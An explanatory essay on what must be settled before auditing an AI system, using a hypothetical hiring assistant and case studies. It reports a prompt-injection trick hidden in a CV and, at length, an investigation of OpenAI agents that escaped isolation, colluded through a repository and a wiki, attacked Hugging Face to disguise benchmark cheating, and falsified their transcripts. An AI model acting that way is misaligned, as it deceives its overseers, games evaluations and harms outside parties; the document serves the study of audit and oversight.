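# What must be settled before an AI system can be audited: scope, rights and standards, threat model and verification

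## What an AI audit is and what a test score can show

In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. Companies commission some audits to reassure customers, and the law requires others. New York City requires a "bias audit" of software that employers use to screen candidates, and the European Union requires independent audits of the largest online platforms. Much of the evidence comes from test scores. Whether a score counts for or against the conclusion depends on matters that someone has to settle before testing starts. Accountants, who faced this problem long before AI auditors, call these matters preconditions.

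People use the word "audit" loosely. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it, and found that 65.5% proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. They compared the documents with practice in aerospace, where auditors are independent, follow a traceable process under a recognised standard, and test at the level of the requirement, so a claim about a whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. They found large gaps between the AI documents and these expectations. The database searches ended in November 2024 and the sample is mostly academic, so it may not reflect current commercial practice. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, warned that people who argue about "AI audits" often talk past each other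 because they hold different assumptions about what an audit covers and when it happens.

### The parts of an audit

Most definitions of an audit share the same basic elements. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards or rules. The most exact version comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international rules for accountants. Its standard *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers examinations of things other than past financial accounts, such as a sustainability report or compliance with a law. Under this standard, an engagement has a subject, criteria for measuring it, evidence, and a written conclusion. It also has at least three parties: whoever is responsible for the subject, the practitioner who examines it, and the users who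 will rely on the result.

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells employers an AI assistant that ranks job applicants and answers their questions about the job. An employer wants to know whether the assistant treats applicants lawfully, so the software company hires an auditor. The subject of the audit is the assistant as the employer runs it. The criteria might be that selection rates for men and women stay within a stated tolerance, and that answers about deadlines and appeals are correct. The evidence is test results, logs, records and staff interviews, and the conclusion is the auditor's signed opinion. The software company is the auditee. The employer relies on the opinion, and so in a weaker sense do the applicants, although they have not signed an agreement or paid for the audit.

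Criteria are the part that people most often leave out. The IAASB warns that without them, any conclusion is open to individual interpretation. In its example, one evaluator measures customer satisfaction by counting complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, another counts repeat purchases within three months, and the same business gets two different results. Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI applies the point to hiring software in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), arguing that nobody can audit the claim "the system is fair", but an auditor can examine the claim that selection rates across demographic groups stay balanced within a defined tolerance under a named standard.

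### Benchmarks, red teams and other relatives

A benchmark run gives a system a fixed set of tasks and measures how many it gets right. Accountants do something similar in "agreed-upon procedures", where the practitioner carries out steps chosen with the client and reports the factual findings without a conclusion, so readers must draw their own. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) treats one type of audit, the functional audit, as an extension of benchmarking. A functional audit checks whether a system still works as intended after deployment, when a failure may come from the parts around the model.

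Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but an unsuccessful one proves little unless the testers record how hard they tried and what tools they used.

Both activities produce facts, which is different work from weighing them. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, divides outside assessments of AI companies in this way. He classes dangerous-capability tests and security penetration tests as generating facts, and a review of a company's own risk report as analysis. He finds it odd that proposals for AI auditing so often merge the two, since they require different skills. One proposal he criticizes is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which would have auditors of the leading AI companies both verify specific claims and evaluate systems and practices against standards.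 The two sides disagree about who should do which job, but on either view a test score informs the audit's conclusion and cannot replace it.

An impact assessment identifies what harms a system might cause, and to whom. Its product is open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks, whereas an audit has to reach an outcome. An exploratory investigation is a search for problems or evidence without fixed criteria to pass or fail. Journalists and civil-society groups have done much of this work on deployed systems, usually without the company's cooperation. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, exclude such work from their definition of an audit because the investigators lack formal access to the system. They grant that it uncovers real flaws and that the research literature widely cites it as exemplary auditing. Their narrow definition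 therefore excludes some of the most admired work in the field, but it makes clear what a favourable result means, which an investigation without set criteria cannot do.

### Where the idea of preconditions comes from

An older accounting framework listed preconditions, but accountants only had to consider them. According to *Exposure Draft Proposed SAAEPS 1*, from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, the revised ISAE 3000 expanded the list and made it a requirement for reports dated from 15 December 2015. Accountants must now establish that the preconditions hold before accepting the work. The left column below gives the IAASB's list in plain words, and the other two translate it.

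| Precondition in ISAE 3000 | For an AI system | For the hiring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The parties' roles and responsibilities are suitable | Someone answers for the system, and someone else examines it | The vendor accepts responsibility for the assistant, and the employer for its own settings |
| The subject is identifiable and open to consistent measurement | The parties can name the system and version, and two testers would be testing the same thing | "The version this employer has run since March", not "our AI" |
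| The criteria are suitable | Different auditors would apply the requirements in much the same way | A tolerance for selection rates, not "fairness" |
| Users can see the criteria | Readers know the yardstick behind the verdict | The employer can read the tolerance and its legal source |
| The auditor expects to obtain the evidence needed | The auditor can reach the system, the records and the staff | Ranking logs exist, and the vendor will hand them over |
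| A written report will contain the conclusion | A dashboard or a press release is not enough | A signed opinion that states its level of assurance |
| The engagement has a rational purpose | The audit covers what its readers will use it for | An audit of the question-answering alone would not help an employer worried about the ranking |

If an item on the list is missing, the accountant must first ask for changes. If none are made, the accountant must decline the work as an assurance engagement unless a law requires it, in which case the report may not claim to follow the standard. The same rule applies if the client restricts the work so tightly that the accountant expects to reach no conclusion. An accountant who discovers only after starting that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing. One who continues must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.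 If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of the subject, the accountant may examine that aspect alone, though the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. For example, an auditor with a sound test for selection rates but no agreed test for "helpful answers" could audit the assistant's ranking but not its chat.

The list has no item for an attacker and doesn't require a numerical pass mark before testing, but an AI auditor needs both. Under ISAE 3000, accountants must stay alert to deliberate misstatement, and they use professional judgement to decide how large an error must be to matter, both when planning and when evaluating the result. AI auditors have to borrow the two missing conditions from other fields, chiefly computer security and statistics.

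### Limited and reasonable assurance

An audit also has a level of assurance, meaning how much confidence its conclusion is meant to give, and the IAASB recognises two levels. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then states a positive opinion that the assistant's selection rates met the criteria in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work and accepts more risk. The auditor might rely on interviews with staff, examine fewer items, or use quarterly totals instead of monthly ones. The conclusion is then stated in a negative form, that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the rates failed the criteria.

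A hurried reader can miss the difference between the two sentences, which is one source of false assurance, meaning confidence that an audit creates but its evidence does not support. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors work from samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB adds that the level of assurance ordinarily cannot be expressed as a number, so "limited" does not mean, say, 80% sure.

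Two rules restrict when an auditor can fall back on limited assurance. Criteria too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance. An auditor who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. Brundage and colleagues base a four-level scale for frontier AI companies on the same distinction between limited and reasonable assurance.

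### From company accounts to algorithms

Lam and colleagues applied this model to algorithms as the "criterion audit", an independent, external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other normative framework. Each criterion must be a condition that an auditor can verify or observe, and it must be precise enough to permit an unambiguous opinion on the available evidence. Lam and colleagues also say that the criteria must be public, the auditors trained and accredited, and the results at least partly open.

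Their procedure has five steps. First, the auditor learns what the system is and how it works through a questionnaire or interviews. The auditee then submits documents meant to satisfy each criterion. Next, the auditor checks that the documents are true, for example by watching staff repeat a bias calculation. The fourth step is a public report with a finding on each criterion, an overall outcome and a formal opinion, and the fifth is a certificate that records the outcome.

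In this design, the auditee runs the tests and the auditor examines how it ran them. Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification, and prefer it partly because auditors who run their own tests end up judging their own work. They concede that direct testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping. Indirect verification avoids one conflict of interest but introduces another, since the auditee tests its own system, and much depends on how thoroughly the auditor checks the documents.

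They tried the framework on New York's hiring law, which requires at least an analysis of disparate impact, meaning differences in how often a tool favours people of different sex, race or ethnicity. They set fourteen main criteria: eight on that analysis, three on who in the company answers for bias, and three on whether the company has assessed its risks. The additions go beyond the law's explicit minimum, and one of their examples shows why they are useful. If recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, a bias calculation that ignores page breaks could miss where people actually lose their chance. For the invented assistant, which produces a ranking, the auditor would have to ask whether "selected" means a high rank, a place on page one, an interview or a job, and the auditee would have to justify its choice.

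The New York law also has a limit that no framework could fix from inside, which is that it does not require a tool to pass. An employer complies if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public, whatever the summary contains. Lam and colleagues also warn that little prevents a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They disclose that they all work for BABL AI, which has sold these audits since 2022, so they have both first-hand knowledge and an interest in seeing audits spread.

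Brown, a co-author of that framework, now argues that the rules of assurance are ready but the criteria are not. He cites the EU's platform audits, for which the European Commission used ISAE 3000 as its benchmark and asked for reasonable assurance. He says audit firms coped with questions about process but had few criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, so each firm wrote its own. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' body for England and Wales, similarly notes in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* that no overarching framework for AI assurance exists. The new standard covers only audits of how organisations manage AI, and a company that manages AI in an orderly way can still deploy a biased ranking tool.

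### One score, five open questions

Suppose the vendor's report on the hiring assistant offers the employer a single figure: the assistant scored 97%.

A test score describes the version of the system that was tested. Changing the standing instructions, a filter or a connected database can alter what a system does even if the underlying model stays the same, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. If the vendor tested in March and has changed nothing since, the score describes the system applicants meet today, but if it connected a new source of CVs in April, the score may be out of date.

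The meaning of a 97% score also depends on what counts as a correct answer. The score may mean that the assistant agreed with past recruiters' choices 97% of the time, which is good only if those recruiters chose lawfully. If they habitually passed over women, the assistant has learned to do the same. An average can also hide where the errors fall. A 97% score on 1,000 test applications leaves 30 wrong. These errors are a nuisance if they are spread evenly, but if all 30 belong to a group of 60 applicants with career gaps due to illness, the assistant got half of that group wrong. Ema and colleagues argue more generally that the parties need to agree on a definition of fairness before a fairness audit begins.

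You also can't tell from the score whether the test included attempts to cheat. An applicant can hide an instruction in white text in a CV, telling the model to rank them first. If the test contained only honest CVs, the assistant could score 97% and still fall for this trick every time. Suppose instead that the test consisted only of such tricks and the assistant resisted 97% of them. A single attempt would have a 3% chance of working, but someone who could make 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

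How the vendor produced the score matters as much. The vendor may have drawn the test cases at random, run them once and kept the logs. Or it may have run the test ten times and reported the best result, or tuned the assistant on the test questions beforehand. Each of these could produce the same 97%, and the employer cannot tell which one happened without the records.

Finally, whether 97% is enough depends on how many errors are acceptable. It is a pass for an employer who would tolerate errors in one case out of twenty, but a failure for a regulator who would tolerate one in a hundred. A vendor who announces a 95% bar after seeing the result might have announced 90% had the assistant scored 92%. The system's answers also vary from run to run, and Brown lists the number of outputs needed for a sufficient sample as an open question.

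Each of the five gaps has a condition that closes it, and the parties can write all five down before anyone runs a test:

- Scope: the system, version, uses, people, period and questions that the audit covers, and what it leaves out.
- Rights and standards: the baseline of rights, laws or standards for the system, and the testable criteria that follow from it.
- Threat model: a written account of who or what could cause harm, with what means, by what route and to whom.
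- Verification: the arrangements for checking that the evidence is authentic and describes the system in use, including what the auditor may see.
- Pass rule: the rule, fixed before testing, for which results count as pass, fail or undecided.

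## Scope: which system, which uses and which questions

The scope of an audit determines what its conclusion applies to. Suppose the employer in the hiring example receives an audit report that opens with this sentence:

> The auditor examined the vendor's AI hiring assistant for fairness and reliability.

The sentence would fit almost any audit of the product, so the employer cannot tell whether it covers the assistant that its own applicants meet. A usable scope statement is longer:

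> The auditor will examine release 4.2 of the hiring assistant as the employer has run it since 2 March 2026, with the vendor's language model, the employer's standing instructions and work-permit filter, and the connected CV database. The audit covers the assistant's use in ranking applicants for shop-floor jobs in the UK and in answering their questions in English about deadlines and appeals. It includes everyone who started an application between 2 March and 31 August 2026, even those who did not finish. The auditor will determine whether women and men reach the first page of the ranking at rates within the agreed tolerance, and whether the answers are correct. The audit leaves out management jobs, other languages, the vendor's computer security, and the interview calendar, which another company runs. The vendor has not disclosed how long it keeps chat logs, so the auditor will draw no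 conclusion about them.

Each detail helps prevent a particular mistake. An audit can examine the model (the trained network that produces the text), the full product around it, or the organisation that develops or runs it. An auditor who tested only the vendor's model would miss a fault in the work-permit filter, because the filter removes people before the model reads their CVs. The version and settings matter because two employers can buy the same product and run it differently. Connected tools bring in data and carry out actions, so the auditor has to name each one, including any that the audit excludes.

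The scope must name the uses because a ranking that works fairly for shop assistants may work unfairly for managers. The people affected are often not the users. The employer uses the AI assistant, but applicants bear the consequences of its mistakes. An applicant who gave up because the chat gave a wrong deadline will be missing from any dataset of completed applications. A six-month audit period includes seasonal hiring that a single week could miss. An auditor who checked only what New York City's hiring-tool law requires would not examine the assistant's answers.

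The list of exclusions should separate what the parties chose to leave out from what the auditor wanted to see but couldn't. The employer might reasonably accept that management jobs were left out, but press the vendor on why the auditor couldn't see the chat logs.

### Clean results over unknown boundaries

When testers find nothing wrong, the value of that result depends on which parts of the system they could examine. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, examine this problem for AI assistants built into phones and computers. A vendor can truthfully say that the model runs on the device even if the operating system gathers emails, calendar entries and screenshots for the model, stores summaries of them, and sends some requests to a remote server.

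Chung and Badhe therefore want the auditor to write a boundary record before any testing. The record names the task, the software version, the account and region, the policy settings, the data sources, the places where data stays, the tools, the routes by which data can leave, and the updates that could change any of these. The auditor interprets important tests only after using the record to establish what the assistant could reach, what the audit excluded and what the auditor could observe.

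Without that record, an auditor can't tell how much a clean result covers. One proposed measure divides the number of times an assistant used forbidden data by the number of chances it had to do so. A rate of zero covers only the sources tested. If the assistant can reach ten sources and the auditor tested six, there is no evidence about the other four, and an auditor who never listed the sources won't know that four are missing. In the hiring example, testers might submit 500 applications and never catch the assistant looking up an applicant's social media. If web search was off in the test copy but on in the employer's copy, those results are no evidence of whether the employer's copy would look it up.

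A failure, however, counts wherever the boundary lies. Chung and Badhe imagine a meeting assistant that may read one calendar event, one folder and some work messages, but no personal email. The auditor hides a code word in the personal email and watches for it in whatever the assistant retrieves or writes. If the code word appears even once, the assistant has failed. If it never appears in 48 chances, Chung and Badhe would call the result inconclusive unless the auditor had registered the coverage beforehand and repeated the tests after changes to the software.

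The record also needs a way to mark what the auditor does not know. Chung and Badhe score protections from 0 to 3 and keep three labels apart from the numbers:

- UD (undetermined) marks a path that applies to the system but that the evidence leaves unresolved, for instance because the company has disclosed nothing about it.
- N/A marks a path that does not exist. The auditor needs evidence of its absence, and the company's silence is not enough.
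- ADJ (adjacent) marks a path that leads into another named system, such as an email app that receives the assistant's draft.

The auditor may not score any of these as zero, because a zero on this scale means that the auditor has positive evidence that a protection is missing or contradicted. An auditor who gave an undisclosed path a zero would be accusing the company of a failure that nobody has shown, and one who gave an absent path a zero would be marking the company down for not protecting data it never collects. In a count of failures, a zero would instead make an untested path look clean.

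Suppose the auditor of the hiring assistant is scoring how it handles stored data. CV storage earns a 2, the vendor will not disclose how long it keeps chat logs, and the assistant makes no voice recordings. If the auditor scores the chat logs and voice recordings as zeros, the average is 0.67, which looks like bad practice; leaving them both out raises it to 2, which looks decent. Chung and Badhe's rules exclude the voice recordings but not the chat logs, so the whole item stays undetermined until the vendor discloses how long it keeps the logs.

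A company also gains nothing under these rules by drawing the boundary narrowly. If it excludes an awkward tool, the tool gets an ADJ entry, which blocks any claim about the complete workflow until someone evaluates it.

Chung and Badhe applied the method to public documents on four products from Apple, Google and Microsoft. Six of the 20 resulting entries were undetermined, including all four on how the products control and announce their use of tools and remote servers. They gave credit for an independent examination of Apple's private AI cloud only for the provisioning controls it covered, not for how the AI service behaves. When one of them and a colleague filled in 20 entries separately, they disagreed on one, which the author scored 1 and the colleague marked undetermined.

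Both work for Google, and they ran none of the tests they propose. Their argument for the gate is logically sound, but they have no evidence yet that auditors who use it catch more failures.

### Narrow scope, broad scope and the whole company

An audit's scope can be precisely defined and still be too narrow. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the US civil-liberties organisation the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) arranges assessments from exploratory to specific.

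| Scope | What the assessor does | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Looks for any harm, without a fixed list | Asks applicants and recruiters to report whatever goes wrong |
| Structured | Works through a set classification of harms | Checks the assistant against a published list of hiring harms |
| Focused | Examines one harm, or one required procedure, in depth | Studies how the assistant treats career gaps due to illness |
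| Specific | Measures one harm with a defined metric or requirement | Compares first-page rates for women and men with the tolerance |

Broad inquiries can uncover problems that nobody foresaw, while specific ones are better at forcing action because a regulator or customer can point to a number and a limit. Bogen warns against pursuing that precision at the expense of broader inquiry. In the hiring example, the assistant could meet the tolerance for women and men and still put every applicant with a career gap at the bottom. The same choice arises in red teaming. A company needs a varied group of testers who can explore freely to discover unforeseen harms, but it may do better with specialists who follow fixed definitions and a protocol when it wants to test one safeguard.

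Bogen also grades assessments by independence. At the low end, a company assesses itself, with the advantage of direct access. In the middle, a reasonably disinterested outsider verifies what the company does. At the high end, investigators face no constraints on what they examine or how they describe it. Independence in this sense depends on who chooses the systems and questions and who controls publication of the findings. It is largely separate from breadth, since an in-house assessment can be broad and an independent one narrow.

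Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, not just its models or products. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. In their view, the risk comes from how software, computing hardware and governance interact, and a model can do harm without reaching a customer. They want auditors of the leading AI companies to examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

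The obvious objection is that such an audit would be slow, expensive and hard to conclude, because few agreed criteria exist for much of what an AI company does. Brundage and colleagues allow a single audit to concentrate on one domain, as long as the audits together cover every component. That seems the right compromise, although someone has to track what the separate audits have missed. They published the proposal in January 2026, and there was a vivid example six months later in an unreleased model at OpenAI.

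### The METR and Redwood investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that act on their own over many steps, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal software repository, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The report attributes roughly 95% of the agents involved to a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered that model.

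Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. They had no criteria for OpenAI to pass or fail, so their work was an investigation rather than an audit. It did have an agreed scope, which they settled with OpenAI on 29 July in the form of seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them internally or kept them for testing?
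2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the key actions, in order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to the software repository on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July.

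The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remediation. It also left out three questions the investigators had earlier proposed for such inquiries: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

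The investigators could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they paraphrased others. They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. They also admit that some of their judgement calls were influenced by a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, though they stand by their findings.

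OpenAI had planned for two days on site. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts of agents' runs, received about 200 more, and returned twice, for two days each time. During the second visit they worked out that their transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI later put the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, which brought the total to about 1,300.

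To check coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent behind each. They traced 93 to an exact action in a transcript and six more to an agent in the set, and estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the message-board activity from 7 to 13 July. Their first draft had no coverage estimate. They also learned from the fuller data that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was part of the name of an agent that organised much of the work. They learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

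Time was still a severe limit. Semafor put the length of the transcripts at about 10,000 novels. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading, and they concede that they cannot rule out that it misled them.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders but objected that the company chose both the investigators and what they saw. The three investigators had six days and no access to the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use that model either. They also could not examine what agents did before 26 June or after 13 July, although the activity began weeks earlier and continued afterwards. A September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI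 had dictated the terms and allowed data on only a single week. The agreed window was 18 days, but virtually all the data dated from 7 July or later, so the claim about a single week of data is nearly right.

One exclusion mattered almost at once, because it covered OpenAI agents' use of DseWiki, a German site for programmers, as a message board. In late August, two researchers searching the open web found more than 15,000 edits on the site and traced them to the agents. According to The Next Web, the episode dated from May, and the researchers had no tip-off or access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The wiki fell outside the agreed dates, and the question of a wider pattern was also out of scope, so the investigators could have done their work correctly without reporting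 the episode.

Readers could also mistake what the investigation confirmed. OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day, 26 August. It accurately describes the METR and Redwood work as an assessment of model behaviour, but the investigators had not seen it before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had breached Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The explanation of that delay therefore rests on OpenAI and on advisers it engaged, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Forlini also points out that OpenAI left out the specific prompt it gave the agents.

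Within those limits, Wijk and colleagues identified the models involved and found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This corrected a common belief that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks, which they had found a way to generate within hours. The answer to OpenAI's added question was yes. An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

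In a post archived by The Code, Greenblatt judged that the team had worked out the overall story and understood the agents' reasoning fairly well on some important topics. The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent.

The critics mostly object to the terms rather than to these findings, and they have a point. The independence was moderate at best by Bogen's test, because OpenAI influenced the questions, the evidence and the published text. The open statement of scope was still useful, because readers can see from it that the findings concern how agents behaved during one week and provide no assurance about OpenAI's safeguards. In November OpenAI announced a pilot for embedded outside evaluators, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access the company's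 chief executive had promised.

### When to reopen the scope

A sound scope statement can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit conclusion state the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. They also propose periodic in-depth reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, new reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

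According to Chung and Badhe, an auditor should repeat the same tests on the new version of a system when any of these change: the model, the operating system, policies, data sources, retention, tools, routes, the user interface or logging. Their example is Recall, a Microsoft feature that saves searchable snapshots of a user's screen. Microsoft's 2024 redesign changed how users opt in, how the system isolates the data and who can open it, so an auditor could not reuse the old labels.

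For the hiring assistant, a new language model means repeating the ranking tests and the chat tests, even if the vendor changes none of the instructions. If the employer connects the interview calendar to the ranking, the calendar becomes part of the system, although the scope statement excluded it. A new use is easier to miss. If the employer started ranking its own staff for promotion with the same release and settings, the software logs would not show the change, even though it would affect different people and different laws might apply.

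Sometimes an auditor discovers partway through that the scope was wrong, as the METR and Redwood team did when most of the agents' activity turned out to be missing from their data. Widening the scope then strengthens the result, but narrowing it after the results are in is far more suspect, because the parties can drop whatever failed. Chung and Badhe guard against this by having the auditor decide which paths matter before looking at any outcomes, and record doubtful ones as undetermined. If the vendor and the employer have to cut something from the audit of the hiring assistant, the auditor should publish the original scope beside the new one, with the date of the change and the reason for it.

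## Rights and standards: what the system is measured against

Once the scope is settled, the auditor needs a baseline to measure the system against. In the research review *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) sorted baselines into technical, legal and ethical.

A technical baseline sets requirements for properties such as accuracy, robustness and safety. It might require the hiring assistant to read employment dates correctly in 99 of every 100 CVs. A legal baseline comes from legislation, such as the UK's Equality Act 2010, which forbids employers to discriminate on grounds including sex, race and disability. An ethical baseline consists of voluntary principles, which a company can write itself or borrow from a body such as the OECD. In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to assess whether its use of AI in drug development matched its published ethics principles.

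In practice the types overlap. An auditor can't check compliance with discrimination law without technical measurements, and few people would call an unlawful or unreliable system ethical. But a system can meet one baseline and fail another, as two of Mökander's cases show. In one, a woman with a strong CV could not get a job because a data-scraping program had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode who had an alleged criminal offence on file. The employer, the data company and the applicant would all have gained from a correct record, so a technical baseline is enough to catch the error. In the other, the facial-recognition company Clearview AI had gathered billions of photographs from social media without asking the people in them. The public objected to how the company had built the system and what it was for, which a test of its accuracy would not have assessed.

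### What makes a criterion suitable

The auditor turns the baseline into testable criteria, which the IAASB requires to have five qualities. The table applies each quality to the hiring assistant.

| Quality | What it means | A criterion that lacks it | A better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps readers decide something | "The assistant opens 99% of CV files", for an employer worried about bias | Women and men reach the first page at similar rates |
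| Completeness | Nothing is missing that could change the readers' decision | First-page rates for women and men only, when the employer also worries about disabled applicants | The same comparison for disabled and non-disabled applicants as well |
| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results | "Answers are helpful" | "The answer gives the deadline printed in the job advertisement" |
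| Neutrality | The criterion does not slant the result | "The ranking agrees with past recruiters' choices" | "The ranking agrees with a panel that scored the CVs without names or photographs" |
| Understandability | Readers can tell what the result means | "True-positive-rate gap ≤ 0.05" | "Qualified women and qualified men reach the first page at rates within five percentage points" |

The qualities of good criteria can conflict. The criterion "The answer gives the deadline printed in the advertisement" is very reliable, but it doesn't cover whether the assistant was rude or told a disabled applicant not to bother applying. The IAASB leaves auditors to balance the qualities using professional judgement, and warns that criteria designed for a regulator may not suit other readers.

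How much checking a criterion needs depends partly on its source. If it comes from a law, or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process, the auditor may presume that it is suitable, as long as it is relevant to the audit's intended readers and nothing suggests that it is unsuitable. The auditor cannot presume this of criteria that a company writes for its own audit. The IAASB considers an audit more likely to have a rational purpose when its intended readers helped choose the criteria. In the hiring example, that would mean involving at least the employer and preferably some applicants.

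Even a well-known standard can be too general to audit against directly. ICAEW gives the example of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A company has to turn it into specific control objectives for its own business before an auditor can give assurance against it.

### From a right to a threshold

Rights are general, so turning them into audit criteria takes several steps. The usual starting point is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, a harm's severity depends on its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it reaches) and whether it can be put right. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) adapts these factors for testing AI models and adds likelihood, which specialists in business and human rights also use.

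Applied to the hiring assistant, the steps might look like this:

1. **The right.** Applicants have a right to equal treatment. The Equality Act makes this binding on UK employers, and its definition of disability can include a long-term illness.
2. **The harm.** The assistant may rank people lower because of a gap in their work history, and illness causes some of those gaps.
3. **The severity.** An applicant may lose a job that would have brought them back into work. If 60 of 1,000 applicants have such a gap, the group is small, but the assistant could harm nearly everyone in it. A recruiter can correct the ranking while the job is open. Once someone else has been working in it for a month, there is little to be done, and the applicant probably never learns what happened.
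4. **The indicator.** The auditor writes pairs of CVs that are identical except for the gap, submits both, and counts how often only the version with the gap misses the first page.
5. **The threshold.** The parties agree on the largest acceptable number, say 2 in every 100 pairs.

The paired test in step 4 is an old method in social science. Mökander recounts a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with made-up CVs and varied only the names. CVs with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback.

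No formula converts the severity of a harm into a threshold. Severity is a reason for a strict threshold, particularly when nobody can repair the harm, but 2 in 100 is still a choice that someone has to defend. The number of pairs the auditor needs is a separate, statistical question.

### A trial on news headlines

Raman and colleagues tested their method on political news headlines written by language models. Newsrooms already use models for this task, and many people read only the headline. The test case was Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. The researchers chose two rights that a bad headline could harm: access to information, if the headline passes on the falsehood, and freedom of thought, if the model slants the story.

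The researchers took news reports from 14 outlets across the political spectrum and asked five models for headlines, varying the instruction in 12 ways. Two of them labelled 120 of these headlines by hand and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They then labelled the full set automatically using keywords.

| Right | What they measured | Result across the models | Their rating |
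|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Whether the headline corrected the false claim | 53.3% corrected it outright, 28.2% indirectly, 18.5% not at all | Scale medium, scope high, likelihood medium, hard to remedy |
| Freedom of thought | Whether the model strengthened or reversed the original headline's political slant, and how often it named ethnic or migrant groups | 3.0% strengthened it and 0.2% reversed it; every model mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did | Scale high, scope medium, likelihood high, hard to remedy |

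Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best at correcting the claim: 65.8% of its headlines corrected it outright, and 13.8% did not correct it at all. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did worst, at 48.2% and 24.8%. But 72.8% of the Claude headlines that failed to correct the claim mentioned ethnicity, the highest share of any model. Raman and colleagues conclude that Claude makes harm less likely but wider in scope, because its failures single out a vulnerable group.

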